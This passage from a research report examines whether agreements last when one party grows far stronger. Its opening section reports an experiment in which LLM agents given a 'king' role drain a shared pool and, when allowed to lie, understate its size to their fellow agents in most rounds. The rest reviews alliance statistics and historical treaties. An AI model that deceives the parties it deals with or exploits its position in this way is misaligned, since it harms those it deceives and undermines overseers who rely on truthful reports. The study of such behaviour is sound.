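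| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 (fast version) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The survival rate was lower than among equal agents by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. The 34.5% figure depends heavily on which models are included. The drop with a boss averaged 53% for the first six models in the table, five of which are OpenAI's, and 12% for the other five.

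The kings' behavior also varied by model, which the averages don't show. Mistral-Large-3 and Gemma-3-27B took the entire pool in the first round of every run. Gemini-3.1-Flash's king was more restrained. It took an average of 15% of what remained each round, and took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in only one of the twelve rounds, even though its subjects took more than theirs in every round. When Gemini's king could lie, however, the pool lasted only three rounds. GPT-4o's king typically took about $15 a round until the last, when it took about $75, reasoning that in the final month there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration".

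Self-interest alone could explain this restraint. A king who finds $84 in the pool gets $28 by taking it all and $21 by taking nothing. Emptying the pool therefore earns the king at most $7 more and ends an income of around $20 in every later round. A purely selfish king would hold back until the end, much as GPT-4o's king did.

The kings who emptied the pool at once also hurt themselves. When GPT-4o-mini played, all four agents together earned $42 on average before the pool collapsed, whereas GPT-4o's agents averaged $238 each. When asked directly, the six models that Borah tested on this point chose the more profitable long-term strategy in 92% to 96% of test questions. These failures differ from the erosion in the repeated-game models because the kings still depended on the pool. They ended cooperation that was worth far more to them than anything they could take, so a party may not keep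 an arrangement going even when doing so is in its interest.

Lying mainly affected how the pool was divided. In six models that Borah examined, kings misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Five of the six usually understated it, which encourages the others to take less. The pool did not collapse detectably sooner than under a king who could not lie, but the king took a larger share of it. This is a concern for an overseer that relies on a developer's own reports. However, o4-mini's agents could spot every false announcement in a separate test, and their pool still collapsed just as quickly.

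Borah checked whether the models were just playing the part of a greedy king. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made no meaningful difference to how GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models given this test, behaved. The agents could not talk, make promises or punish one another, so there was no agreement for the king to break. All four agents were copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show how an AI agent would treat people or a weaker model. There were also only five runs. The models date from 2024 to 2026, and the newer ones showed no sign of being more restrained.

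The game comes from an earlier experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker, in which 280 people played a single round in groups of four. Borah writes that the king's position alone was enough to break down cooperation among people too, and that GPT-4o kings took about as much in the first round as human kings did. That second comparison is unreliable because it assumes the three subjects left around $13 of the $120. The rules let them take no more than $90, so at least $30 should have been left.

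The most useful result for designing agreements is that the pool lasted longer when the dominant agent had the same $30 limit as everyone else (a "boss") than when it had no limit (a "king"). Across six models, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. With GPT-5, it lasted all 12 rounds with a boss and 3.8 with a king. The limit worked without changing the dominant agent's goals, but the software enforced it, and no agent could become strong enough to remove it.

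## Statistical studies of alliances and treaties

In most laboratory games, the players' power stays fixed and they make no promises to each other. Military alliances are better evidence because states put their promises in writing, wars sometimes show whether they keep them, and the members' relative power can change a great deal while an alliance lasts. But states choose their allies and what to promise them, and nobody assigns power to states at random. A pattern in the data may therefore reflect those choices rather than the effect of power.

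### How often states keep alliance promises in war

Early studies suggested that a state's allies joined it in war only about 25% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with theories of why leaders form alliances. But many alliances never promise that the members will fight together. Some promise only neutrality or consultation, and others apply only to attacks by certain enemies or in certain regions. When Leeds and colleagues compared what each state did with what it had promised, using data from 1816 to the Second World War, they found that alliances were reliable 74.5% of the time.

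*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003 and found that states honoured their commitments 50% of the time, though the rate differed sharply before and after 1945. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a review of this research for Norway's defence research institute, looks at the defence pacts in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, which states honoured 41% of the time. Storm's counts and percentages imply that states kept 36 of 59 promises before 1945 and 6 of 43 from then on.

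Part of that collapse comes from the definition of keeping a promise. A state counts as having honoured a defence pact only if it joined the war, which means sending at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100 people in battle. An ally that only sends weapons or moves its fleet into the area counts as breaking its promise. The United States therefore counts as keeping none of its alliance promises after 1945, although most of its two-country defence treaties say only that each side will "act to meet the common danger", without saying how. The wars counted against it include the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, in which it could not have joined either side without fighting another ally.

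The alliances tested by war are also an unrepresentative sample. Storm calculates that war tested 53% of the defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944, compared with 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. An enemy has more reason to attack a state whose allies look unreliable, and an alliance that deters every attack never appears in the data. In a post for the blog Political Violence at a Glance, Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies look like better allies only because they tend to be in peaceful surroundings, where their allies seldom call on them.

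The newest estimate is higher again, with Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) concluding in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars invoked over two centuries. They also find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but trace this to a small number of closely related cases. States seem to have kept most of their wartime promises and broken a large minority. The evidence for a general decline in reliability since 1945 is much weaker.

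None of these averages shows whether a change in power makes a breach more likely. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, tested this with data from 1816 to 1944. States whose power had changed since they signed the alliance were more likely to break their promises in war. Major powers were also more likely to do so.

### Why alliances end early

Most alliances end without a war testing them. In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) studied what happened to 304 two-member alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. They published the work in 2007 as *Terminating Alliances*, but the figures here come from the 2006 version. In 105 cases, a member violated the alliance or abandoned it early. In 75, the two sides replaced it with different obligations. Another 47 ran to their scheduled end, and 33 ended because an outside power took away a member's independence.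 The other 44 were still in force in 2001 or had been replaced by a new treaty with the same main obligations.

Alliances that ended in violation lasted 8.8 years on average, slightly longer than the 7.9 years for those that ran their course. An agreement's duration is therefore a poor guide to whether its members kept it.

Leeds and Savun measured power with an index of each state's share of the world's military, industrial and population resources. They recorded a change in power once either ally's share had risen or fallen by more than 10% from its level when the alliance began. For example, a rise from 5% of the world total to 5.6% would count. They estimated how this and other changes affected the risk that an alliance would end early. The table converts their estimates into percentages.

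| Condition | Risk of any early end | Risk of violation | Risk of renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ally's power has changed | +88% | +154% | +30% (not significant) |
| An ally's political institutions have changed | +53% | +76% | +15% (not significant) |
| The outside threat to an ally has fallen | +62% | +37% (not significant) | +67% (weak evidence) |
| An ally has formed a new outside alliance | +226% | +119% | +520% |
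| One ally is a major power and the other is not | −54% | −59% | −46% |

These are relative risks. If an alliance would otherwise have a 5% chance of ending early in a given year, an 88% increase raises that chance to about 9%.

A change in power thus has a larger estimated effect than a change in domestic politics or in outside threats, and it predicts violation much better than it predicts renegotiation. The result for power held when Leeds and Savun replaced the 10% threshold with others from 5% to 30%. The result for threat was statistically significant only when they defined a fall in threat as one of more than 30%. They also warn against taking the huge effect of new alliances at face value, because some states look for a new ally when they already want to leave the old one.

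The last row of the table matters most for agreements between unequal parties. A change in power makes an alliance more fragile, but alliances that pair a major power with a minor one are less likely to end in violation. Leeds and Savun draw on the political scientist James Morrow's argument that the major power in such an alliance provides protection in exchange for something else, such as support on other issues. Each ally then depends on the other, as did the parties in the laboratory experiments where cooperation survived unequal power.

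This result seems to conflict with Leeds's earlier finding that major powers break more promises, but the two studies measure different things. The earlier study covers what states do when a war triggers their alliance obligations, while Leeds and Savun count violations at any time, including in peacetime. A minor power may have a protector that seldom abandons the alliance but is less dependable when fighting starts.

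The measure of power is also too crude to show what a widening gap does. It treats growth and decline alike and ignores which ally changed. If a minor power allied with a major one doubles its share of world resources, the gap between them narrows, but this counts as the same "change in power" as if the major power had widened its lead. The index would miss a lead in technology that had not yet affected a state's army, industry or population. The study is good evidence that shifts in power in either direction unsettle alliances between states, but weaker evidence about agreements between a regulator and a developer, since neither can conquer or defend the other. Nobody has comparable data on agreements between people and AI systems.

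Of the 75 renegotiated alliances, 39 ended up with weaker obligations. When Leeds and Savun analysed these separately, the pattern looked more like that of the violations, though they thought 39 cases were too few for firm conclusions. The models of shifting terms would predict this pattern if some allies threatened a breach to escape part of their obligations. Changes that did not alter the main military obligations were counted as no change, so smaller concessions do not appear in the data.

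The terms of an alliance seem to affect how it ends. Alliances that also covered non-military matters, such as trade, had a 62% lower risk of violation. Those with a time limit were 168% more likely to end in renegotiation, but no less likely to end in violation. But friendly states may be the ones that sign broad treaties, and Leeds and Savun say that their study's design cannot separate the effect of a clause from the reasons for including it.

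A change in who governs a state can affect its alliances as much as a change in its capabilities. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel studied alliances between 1919 and 2001 and found that non-democracies were more likely to abandon an alliance early after a change in the groups that supported the government. Similar changes in democracies had no such effect.

### Expected shifts in power and war

Leeds and Savun study shifts in power that have already happened. In Fearon's model, a declining state fights because it expects a shift, but researchers cannot observe leaders' expectations. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, therefore built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used its forecasts instead. When a state's forecast chance of winning a future war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against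 it.

This supports the claim that a party may act before its rival outgrows it. It does not show that leaders reasoned as they do in Fearon's model, because the researchers, not the leaders, made the forecasts. Forecasts based on past trends also provide little information about abrupt breakthroughs.

### Leaving international organisations

A state that is unhappy with an agreement can often leave it lawfully, because withdrawal clauses are pervasive, according to Helfer (2005) in *Exiting Treaties*. But states rarely use them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across 198 countries and 534 organisations. They find no recent increase, though their count stops before January 2026, when the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies.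 Only a handful of those bodies are formal organisations of the kind they study.

Countries are more likely to withdraw when they are losing power relative to others, whereas Firm A might leave the battery agreement because it has outgrown its partner. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain the pattern among countries by treating withdrawal as a bargaining move. Like Fearon's declining state, a country that is losing power has reason to force a decision now, while a rising one can expect better terms if it waits.

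The finding is about whether a country's power is rising or falling, not the size of the gap, so a declining country may still be the strongest member by far. Rising countries may be getting the terms changed from inside, so the finding doesn't show that they are content with them.

Threats to leave are much more common than departures, and by some calculations about 90% of them are not carried out. A powerful member can still change the terms of an agreement by threatening to leave. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, and withdrew the threat after negotiating lower costs for itself. A list of exits would not include this case.

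About half of the countries that withdraw from international organisations later return, after either the organisation or the country's own politics has changed. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024) casts doubt on the idea that withdrawals generally end organisations, though later work by the same researchers reports a higher risk when a founding member leaves. Countries are more likely to withdraw when their preferred policies have moved away from those of other members, but populism and nationalism do not consistently predict withdrawal.

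### Whether breaking a promise costs a state later

There is some evidence that states that break agreements find it harder to gain allies later. In *The Costs of Reneging* (2008), Douglas Gibler examined which pairs of states formed alliances. *Previous commitments & future promises* (2009) summarises his finding that leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form new ones. Crescenzi and colleagues, in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012), likewise found that states prefer allies with a record of keeping their commitments.

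Both findings would make sense if other states avoid partners that have broken promises, but a leader who has lost interest in alliances might also break old ones and seek fewer new ones, even if other states were still willing to ally. If reputation attaches to leaders, as Gibler's result suggests, a new government may be able to start with a fairly clean record.

States sometimes ally with partners they know to be unreliable. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* starts from this puzzle and looks for the effects of reputation in the make-up of the treaties states sign. A state with a poor record may still find allies but get worse terms, in which case counting new alliances would understate the penalty.

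Leaving an organisation also seems to harm the departing country, even when the rules permit it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, argue that market analysts and other governments see withdrawal as backing out of a commitment. In a later summary of the research, they report that withdrawal damages a country's reputation as a reliable partner.

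It is less clear whether strong states suffer smaller losses when they break their word. Leeds argued in 2003 that major powers do, and they break their word more often, which fits her argument. But she inferred the smaller losses from this behaviour. A major power might break more promises because it needs its allies less, even if its reputation suffers as much as any other state's would.

The penalty for breaking a promise may also depend on what the other allies want. In *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, Henry disputes the common assumption that if the United States abandoned one ally, its other alliances would suffer at once. Allies that fear being dragged into a war more than being abandoned may welcome the disloyalty. A strong party could therefore break a promise to one partner and keep the trust of the others if they disliked what the promise required.

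### When keeping a promise costs little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that a high rate of compliance can simply mean that an agreement requires little. Other scholars had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think, because states usually comply with treaties even without much of it. Downs and colleagues replied that states mostly sign treaties that require only small departures from what they would have done anyway. They argued that a more demanding treaty needs stronger enforcement because its members have more to gain by cheating.

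A treaty with a higher compliance rate can prevent fewer missiles. Suppose ten states plan to build 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 missiles. If they agree on a limit of 90, only the state planning 100 has to cut back. Compliance is 100%, and the treaty prevents 10 missiles. If they agree on a limit of 50 instead, the states planning 60, 70 and 80 cut back to 50, while the two largest cheat and build what they had planned. Compliance is only 80%, but the treaty prevents 60 missiles.

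Alliances are a partial answer to this argument. Going to war for another country is a serious commitment, so it is hard to dismiss a two-thirds rate of compliance as the result of easy promises. Leeds and Savun's results also count against the strongest form of the sceptical view that states promise to fight only where they would have fought anyway. If an alliance only recorded what its members already wanted, its terms should stop mattering once circumstances changed. Yet Leeds and Savun found that alliances that also covered other issues were less likely to end in violation, even after allowing for changes in power and politics. The care states take over what to promise also suggests that they expect a promise to bind them at least a little, since they would have no reason to weaken a treaty they could break without consequences.

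Still, the argument of Downs and colleagues raises a serious problem for studying how agreements fare as a capability gap widens. Suppose the two largest states in the example grow stronger and persuade the others to raise the limit from 50 to 100. Compliance rises from 80% to 100% and nobody leaves, but the treaty no longer reduces the number of missiles. Data on violations and exits would show an improvement. Researchers can detect the loss only by comparing the terms of successive agreements, as they have done for the treaties between the United States and Native nations.

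## Historical cases of agreements under growing inequality

A single case can show details that averages across hundreds of treaties hide, such as which party grew stronger, whether it still needed the other, who could punish a breach, and whether the agreement broke, lapsed, changed or held. When the United States and Native nations began making treaties, each side had real power to hurt the other, but the Native nations later lost nearly all of theirs.

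### United States treaties with Native nations

In the 1780s and 1790s the United States had a small army, heavy debts, and British and Spanish neighbours who might arm its enemies. In 1791 a confederacy of Native nations destroyed most of an American army in what is now Ohio, killing more than 600 soldiers. Thomas Jefferson wrote the next year that sending troops against settlers who intruded on Native land would cost less than fighting the wars those settlers provoked. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes treaties in this period as a practical alternative for colonising powers that could not win a war.

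Native nations' bargaining position weakened quickly after the War of 1812, as the United States grew stronger and they lost alternatives to dealing with it. Britain stopped backing them against the United States, and Spain gave up Florida. The American population grew from about 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. US law also made the federal government the only lawful buyer of Native land. An act of 1790 banned private purchases, and in 1823 the Supreme Court refused to recognise titles that individuals had bought directly from Native nations.

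In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling (2014) summarises his 2012 article, *U.S. treaty making with American Indians*. He digitised about 600 agreements made between 1784 and 1911, used software to compare their wording, and placed each on a scale from mild to harsh according to what it required of the Native signatories. Terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States gained the power to drive harder bargains. Spirling found little evidence that they changed in 1871, when Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with Native nations and the House of Representatives gained a larger say.

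Spirling concludes that particular institutions make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming power, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. The 1871 reform changed which American politicians handled the agreements and was not designed to protect Native nations. Terms were already harsh by then, so they had less room to get worse. Spirling also infers the effect of power from timing, but other things changed in the 1820s, including new court rulings and growing pressure from settlers. Even so, the direction of the effect fits the limited-commitment models, in which a party with a better outside option gets better terms before anyone abandons the agreement.

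Those models do not explain why bargaining gave way to war when the two sides could have settled on a lower price. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, sought an explanation in the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. Suppose settlers can buy a valley for $30,000 or drive out its owners at a cost of $50,000. If they must pay the full cost themselves, they will buy. If a national army does the fighting and taxpayers cover nearly all the cost, the settlers will lobby for war, although the country as a whole loses by it. Anderson and McChesney added that a standing army creates "a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare" (quoted in *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*). They also thought bargaining became harder as the frontier moved west, where nomadic nations' claims to land were less clearly defined.

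Treaties between the United States and Native American nations far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, and battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, according to a summary quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. That summary dates the standing army to the war with Mexico in the 1840s. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* puts its rise after the Civil War, which would be too late to explain why battles first overtook treaties. On either date, the army came after the treaty terms had worsened. The gap in power seems to have changed the price of land first, and war came later, when the people who wanted the land no longer had to pay for the fighting.

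A count of treaties can also make the early period look more consensual than it was. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, object to treating raiding and trading as alternatives. In their model, settlers choose how much violence to use before they make an offer, and the Native nation chooses how strongly to resist. The settlers then offer to pay for the land, and the two sides fight for it if the nation refuses.

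A simplified example shows how coercion can benefit the stronger party even when a treaty follows. Suppose a nation values its land at 100 and has a 70% chance of keeping it in a war. Ignoring the other losses from war, it will refuse any offer worth less than 70. If its chance falls to 20%, it will accept 20. Settlers who spread disease or drive away game before the talks reduce both the land's value to the nation and its chance of winning a war, so they can offer even less. In each case the land changes hands by treaty without a battle, so a count of battles would miss the coercion.

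A nation's dependence on settlers' goods similarly lowers the price settlers must pay for its land. If the goods are worth only half their price to the nation, settlers must spend 40 to provide 20 of value. Once the nation relies on those goods, spending 20 is enough. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo find that dependence makes outright seizure less likely because settlers can then buy the land profitably. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) tests a theory of force on the treaties themselves and likewise concludes that the government used its military superiority to reduce the prices it paid.

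The United States also broke treaties openly. In 1868 it promised the Lakota and their allies a reservation that included the Black Hills, and agreed that any later cession would need the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men. An army expedition found gold there in 1874. Congress then cut off food supplies until the Lakota gave up the hills, and took the land in 1877 with signatures from only about a tenth of the men. The signature rule was meant to guard against this kind of pressure, but it depended on the stronger party to apply it.

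Congress ended treaty-making in 1871 but agreed to honour the roughly 368 treaties that the United States had already ratified, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. Further agreements followed under other names, and the older treaties kept the force of law, as *Treaties and Treaty Making* notes. In 1974 a federal judge used treaties from the 1850s to award tribes in Washington State up to half of the harvestable salmon in their traditional fishing waters. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation for the Black Hills, but the Lakota have refused the money because they want the land. The treaties had failed to protect the tribes that signed them while the gap in power was widening. But because the treaties remained law in the stronger party's courts, later generations could recover some of what had been promised.

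Native nations saw the danger of bargaining separately with the United States. In 1786 a confederacy that included the Haudenosaunee, Shawnee and Delaware told Congress that land cessions should require the consent of every member nation. American negotiators kept making treaties with individual nations, and the confederacy could not stop them after its military defeat in 1794.

### Medieval merchants against stronger rulers

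Merchants in medieval Europe were more successful at acting together. A ruler who wanted foreign trade would promise to protect visiting merchants and their goods. Once they arrived, he could confiscate their cargo or save money by not protecting them from attack. In Boston, England, around 1241, English traders beat and robbed a group of Flemish merchants after a dispute over a loan. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argue that merchant guilds solved this problem by making rulers' promises believable.

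They argue that when few merchants visit a town, its ruler loses noticeably if one stays away, but as trade grows and many visit, he can cheat one of them and hardly miss the trade. Greif's later chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* proves that when trade reaches its most valuable level, a single merchant's threat to leave cannot protect him, however patient the ruler is.

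Suppose x merchants bring trade worth 200x − x² a year. Trade peaks at 10,000 with 100 merchants, but the hundredth merchant adds only 1. The ruler collects 12% of the value of trade in tax and spends 8% on protection, which leaves him 4%. His discount factor is 0.8, so losing 1 in every future year is as bad for him as losing 4 today.

If the ruler withholds protection from one merchant, he saves 8. If only that merchant leaves, the ruler loses 0.04 a year, or 0.16 in total. If four friends leave too, he loses 4 in total, which is still less than he saved. But if all 100 merchants leave, he loses 400 a year, or 1,600 in total. Even by cheating every merchant at once, he could save only 800. Leaving together makes the merchants no stronger, and the ruler could still cheat any of them, but he would lose more than he saved.

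Merchants are tempted to break an embargo because, with most others absent, each one who keeps trading becomes valuable enough for the ruler to treat well. In the example, the ruler could believably promise to protect 67 merchants without a guild's help. An embargo that let 67 merchants through would cost him only about 174 in total, so he would gain by cheating all 100. Greif and his co-authors therefore argue that guilds needed a way to punish members who broke an embargo. Many guilds could do so because they controlled who was allowed to trade in the merchants' home towns. Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute that guilds needed this power. In their version, a guild that limits its membership can sustain an efficient level of trade without punishing embargo breakers.

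The dealings between German merchants and Bruges show how much organisation mattered:

- **1280:** After repeated abuses, the Germans and most other foreign merchants moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg. They returned two years later with a new agreement. Bruges respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans, whose local association could not control German traders elsewhere.
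- **1284:** German towns stopped food exports to Norway after Norwegians plundered a German ship. Merchants from Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns excluded them from German trading posts abroad.
- **1307–1309:** The Germans boycotted Bruges by themselves, and this time Bruges kept the agreement that followed.
- **1358–1360:** The Hansa, by then a formal league of German towns, imposed another embargo. Bruges offered special privileges to Cologne, which refused to break ranks, and the city then accepted detailed terms.

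Bruges was always stronger than any one merchant, and its growth as a trading centre made each merchant easier to replace, but it still needed merchants as a group. The agreement failed until the merchants could act together, after which it held on better terms. This suggests that a growing party won't necessarily behave well because more partners are watching, since having more partners also makes each one easier to sacrifice unless the others respond.

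Historians disagree about how typical Bruges was. Dessí and Ogilvie (2004), in *The Political Economy of Merchant Guilds*, point out that most merchant guilds were local associations that did not protect traders abroad. In their account, rulers gave guilds monopolies in exchange for regular payments, and consumers bore the cost. They found no evidence that merchants became safer when rulers gave guarantees to guilds instead of individuals, and they describe guilds attacking one another in foreign ports. Force also served some of the purposes that the theory assigns to boycotts, as when Genoa sent its fleet after the ruler of Ceuta seized Genoese goods in 1231.

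This is strong evidence against a general theory of why guilds arose. It is weaker evidence against the explanation of why Bruges changed its behaviour, since the city gave way after boycotts and tried to split the coalition. Both accounts can also be true at different times, because an alliance that can discipline a stronger party can also exploit outsiders. Greif himself says the Hansa later used its organisation to crush rival traders.

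### The naval treaties and Japan's exit

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. Japanese planners had wanted 70% of the American total instead of 60%. They thought an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, just below that level, and at 60% it would be 1.67 times.

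Japan accepted 60% partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without nearby bases, the Americans would find it hard to use their larger fleet against Japan. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also reasoned that the United States could easily outbuild Japan without a treaty. Japan had a reason to stay in the treaty because it limited the stronger side's advantage as well as confirming it.

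The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. It allowed Japan about 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. Compliance with both treaties was imperfect. Japan and Italy built cruisers over the 10,000-ton limit, but the signatories largely kept to the battleship totals, which were easy to observe.

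Japan left the Washington treaty under the treaty's terms, which allowed any signatory to end it for all five by giving two years' notice, with the end of 1936 as the earliest date. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. It then asked for equal ceilings at a new conference in London and walked out in January 1936 when the others refused. The limits on fleet size in the Washington treaty and the 1930 London treaty lapsed at the end of that year.

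A change in power partly explains why Japan left the naval treaties. The United States had not built all the ships the treaties allowed, while Japan had built close to its limits, so Japan's navy was stronger relative to the American navy than the official ratio implied. In March 1934 Congress authorised construction up to the full American allowance. Japan could therefore expect its relative strength to fall if it stayed. Its conquest of Manchuria in 1931 had also made war with the United States easier to imagine.

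When Japan abandoned the naval limits, American industry was still several times larger than its own, and Katō's argument that Japan would lose an unlimited race remained correct. In 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the fleet by about 70%. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from roughly 70% of American strength in 1941 to 30% in 1944. That forecast gave them a reason to fight early, much as in Fearon's model, but abandoning the limits had helped cause the decline they feared.

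Domestic politics better explains why Japan's leaders stopped accepting Katō's reasoning. The naval staff opposed the London treaty, and critics accused Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi of usurping the emperor's authority over the armed forces by signing it. A nationalist shot him in November 1930, and he died the following year. Naval officers murdered another prime minister in 1932. By 1934 opponents of the treaties had pushed many of their defenders out of senior naval posts. Inequality contributed to Japan's exit because the unequal ratio was humiliating at home and gave these opponents an easy grievance, even though the material case for keeping the agreement was still strong.

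The remaining powers tried to prepare for Japan's absence. In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France agreed to limit battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy did not accept it by April 1937. Japan declined, and the higher limit took effect. In AI safety policy terms, this was a competitor clause. It preserved the agreement by letting members match an outsider, but it removed most of the restraint.

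### A leading state that limits itself

After the Second World War, the United States was the strongest state and produced perhaps half of the world's manufactured goods, yet it helped write rules that applied to itself and built institutions that gave weaker states a voice. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry asks why. He argues that a state that has just won a major war can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or offer them a bargain. Under the bargain, the winner accepts some limits on how it uses its power, and weaker states accept its leadership because they no longer fear domination or abandonment.

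A leading state that accepts restraint under shared rules can rely less on coercion, and the rules may outlast its advantage. Ikenberry expects larger gaps in power to make this bargain more attractive, since the leader has more advantage to preserve and the weaker states have more to fear. Democracy makes the leader's restraint believable because allies can watch an open government make decisions and lobby it to change them.

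Ikenberry's mechanism reverses Fearon's problem of the rising state. A leader has a selfish reason to create rules that will protect it later if it expects its lead to shrink, but much less reason if it expects its lead to keep growing. For agreements under a widening gap, the mechanism is therefore most promising when the stronger party believes it is near its peak.

His critics doubt that the institutions bound the United States tightly. It kept a veto in the United Nations Security Council and enough votes in the International Monetary Fund to block major changes there. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 obliges each NATO member to respond to an attack on another with "such action as it deems necessary". Randall Schweller's *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001) questions whether institutions can restrain a dominant state and gives more weight to the Soviet threat. On that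 view, the United States treated its allies well because it needed them against the Soviet Union.

The end of the Cold War was a partial test of Ikenberry's argument. The Soviet threat disappeared in 1991 and the gap between the United States and everyone else widened, yet NATO survived and took in new members, which supports his view. In 2003, however, the United States invaded Iraq without Security Council approval, and no institution stopped it or imposed a serious penalty. The institutions seem to have made cooperation easier to continue without greatly penalising the United States for acting alone.

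Some American exits from agreements came long before 2025. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, a central American promise in the postwar monetary system. Western Europe and Japan had recovered from the war by then and held more dollars than American gold reserves could cover. The United States abandoned the promise when its relative position had weakened and the promise had become expensive to keep. Governments then rewrote the rules to allow floating currencies, and the International Monetary Fund continued under the new rules.

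The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 were broader. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and both departures took effect a year later. In July 2025 the government announced that it would leave UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, at the end of December 2026. In January 2026 it issued a list of 66 bodies to leave, including the treaty that underlies international climate negotiations. The list did not include NATO, the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank.

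These exits were mostly lawful, though they did not always meet the agreed terms. When the United States joined the World Health Organization in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice if it paid what it owed for the current year. It left without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025. The government also weakened its trade obligations without leaving the World Trade Organization. It blocked appointments to the organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, and in 2025 it imposed tariffs far above the ceilings it had accepted.

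A widening gap in capabilities does not explain the timing of American withdrawals well. The United States left UNESCO in 1984, rejoined in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and then gave notice of another withdrawal. It left the Paris agreement in 2020 and rejoined within months. American capabilities did not rise and fall on that schedule, but the party in power often changed. China's growth has also narrowed some of the American lead, so if anything, the withdrawals fit the finding that states leave more often when they are losing relative power.

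The size of the United States' lead may still explain why it was able to leave. A small country that walked out of so many bodies would risk losing aid, markets or protection that it could not replace, while the United States could expect other governments to keep dealing with it. Its power allowed domestic opponents of these institutions to act on their preferences with fewer immediate consequences, but did not itself cause the withdrawals. Congress guarded against this danger in the case of NATO with a law, passed in December 2023, that forbids a president to withdraw without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

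### New START, an agreement between near equals

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia shows that rough equality does not guarantee that an agreement will last. It took effect in February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries were far from equal in wealth or conventional strength but close to equal in the weapons the treaty covered. Either could answer a breach by loading stored warheads onto its missiles.

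The treaty also allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. These stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 it suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, though it promised to respect the numerical limits. The United States then withheld data of its own. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

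New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The two governments made no formal agreement before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a treaty limit for the first time since the early 1970s, apart from short gaps between earlier agreements.

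The war in Ukraine had destroyed much of the trust and routine contact behind the treaty. China, which was not a party, had roughly 600 warheads by 2025 and was quickly adding more, and American officials were reluctant to accept limits that did not apply to it. These two developments explain the treaty's end far better than any shift in the balance between the parties. Even when two parties remain equal, a country outside the agreement can change how much the agreement's limits benefit one of them.

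The United States and Russia nevertheless stayed at or near the treaty's limits for almost six years after inspections stopped. In a simple repeated game with a known final period, both sides would have cheated from the start. Satellites still gave each side some information, and neither had much to gain from a few extra warheads when the other could match them.

### Comparing the five cases

| Agreement | Who grew stronger | Did that party still need the other? | Who could punish a breach? | What happened |
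|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties with Native nations | The United States | Much less after 1815 | Native nations at first, and later almost nobody | Harsher terms and open breaches, though ratified treaties stayed in law |
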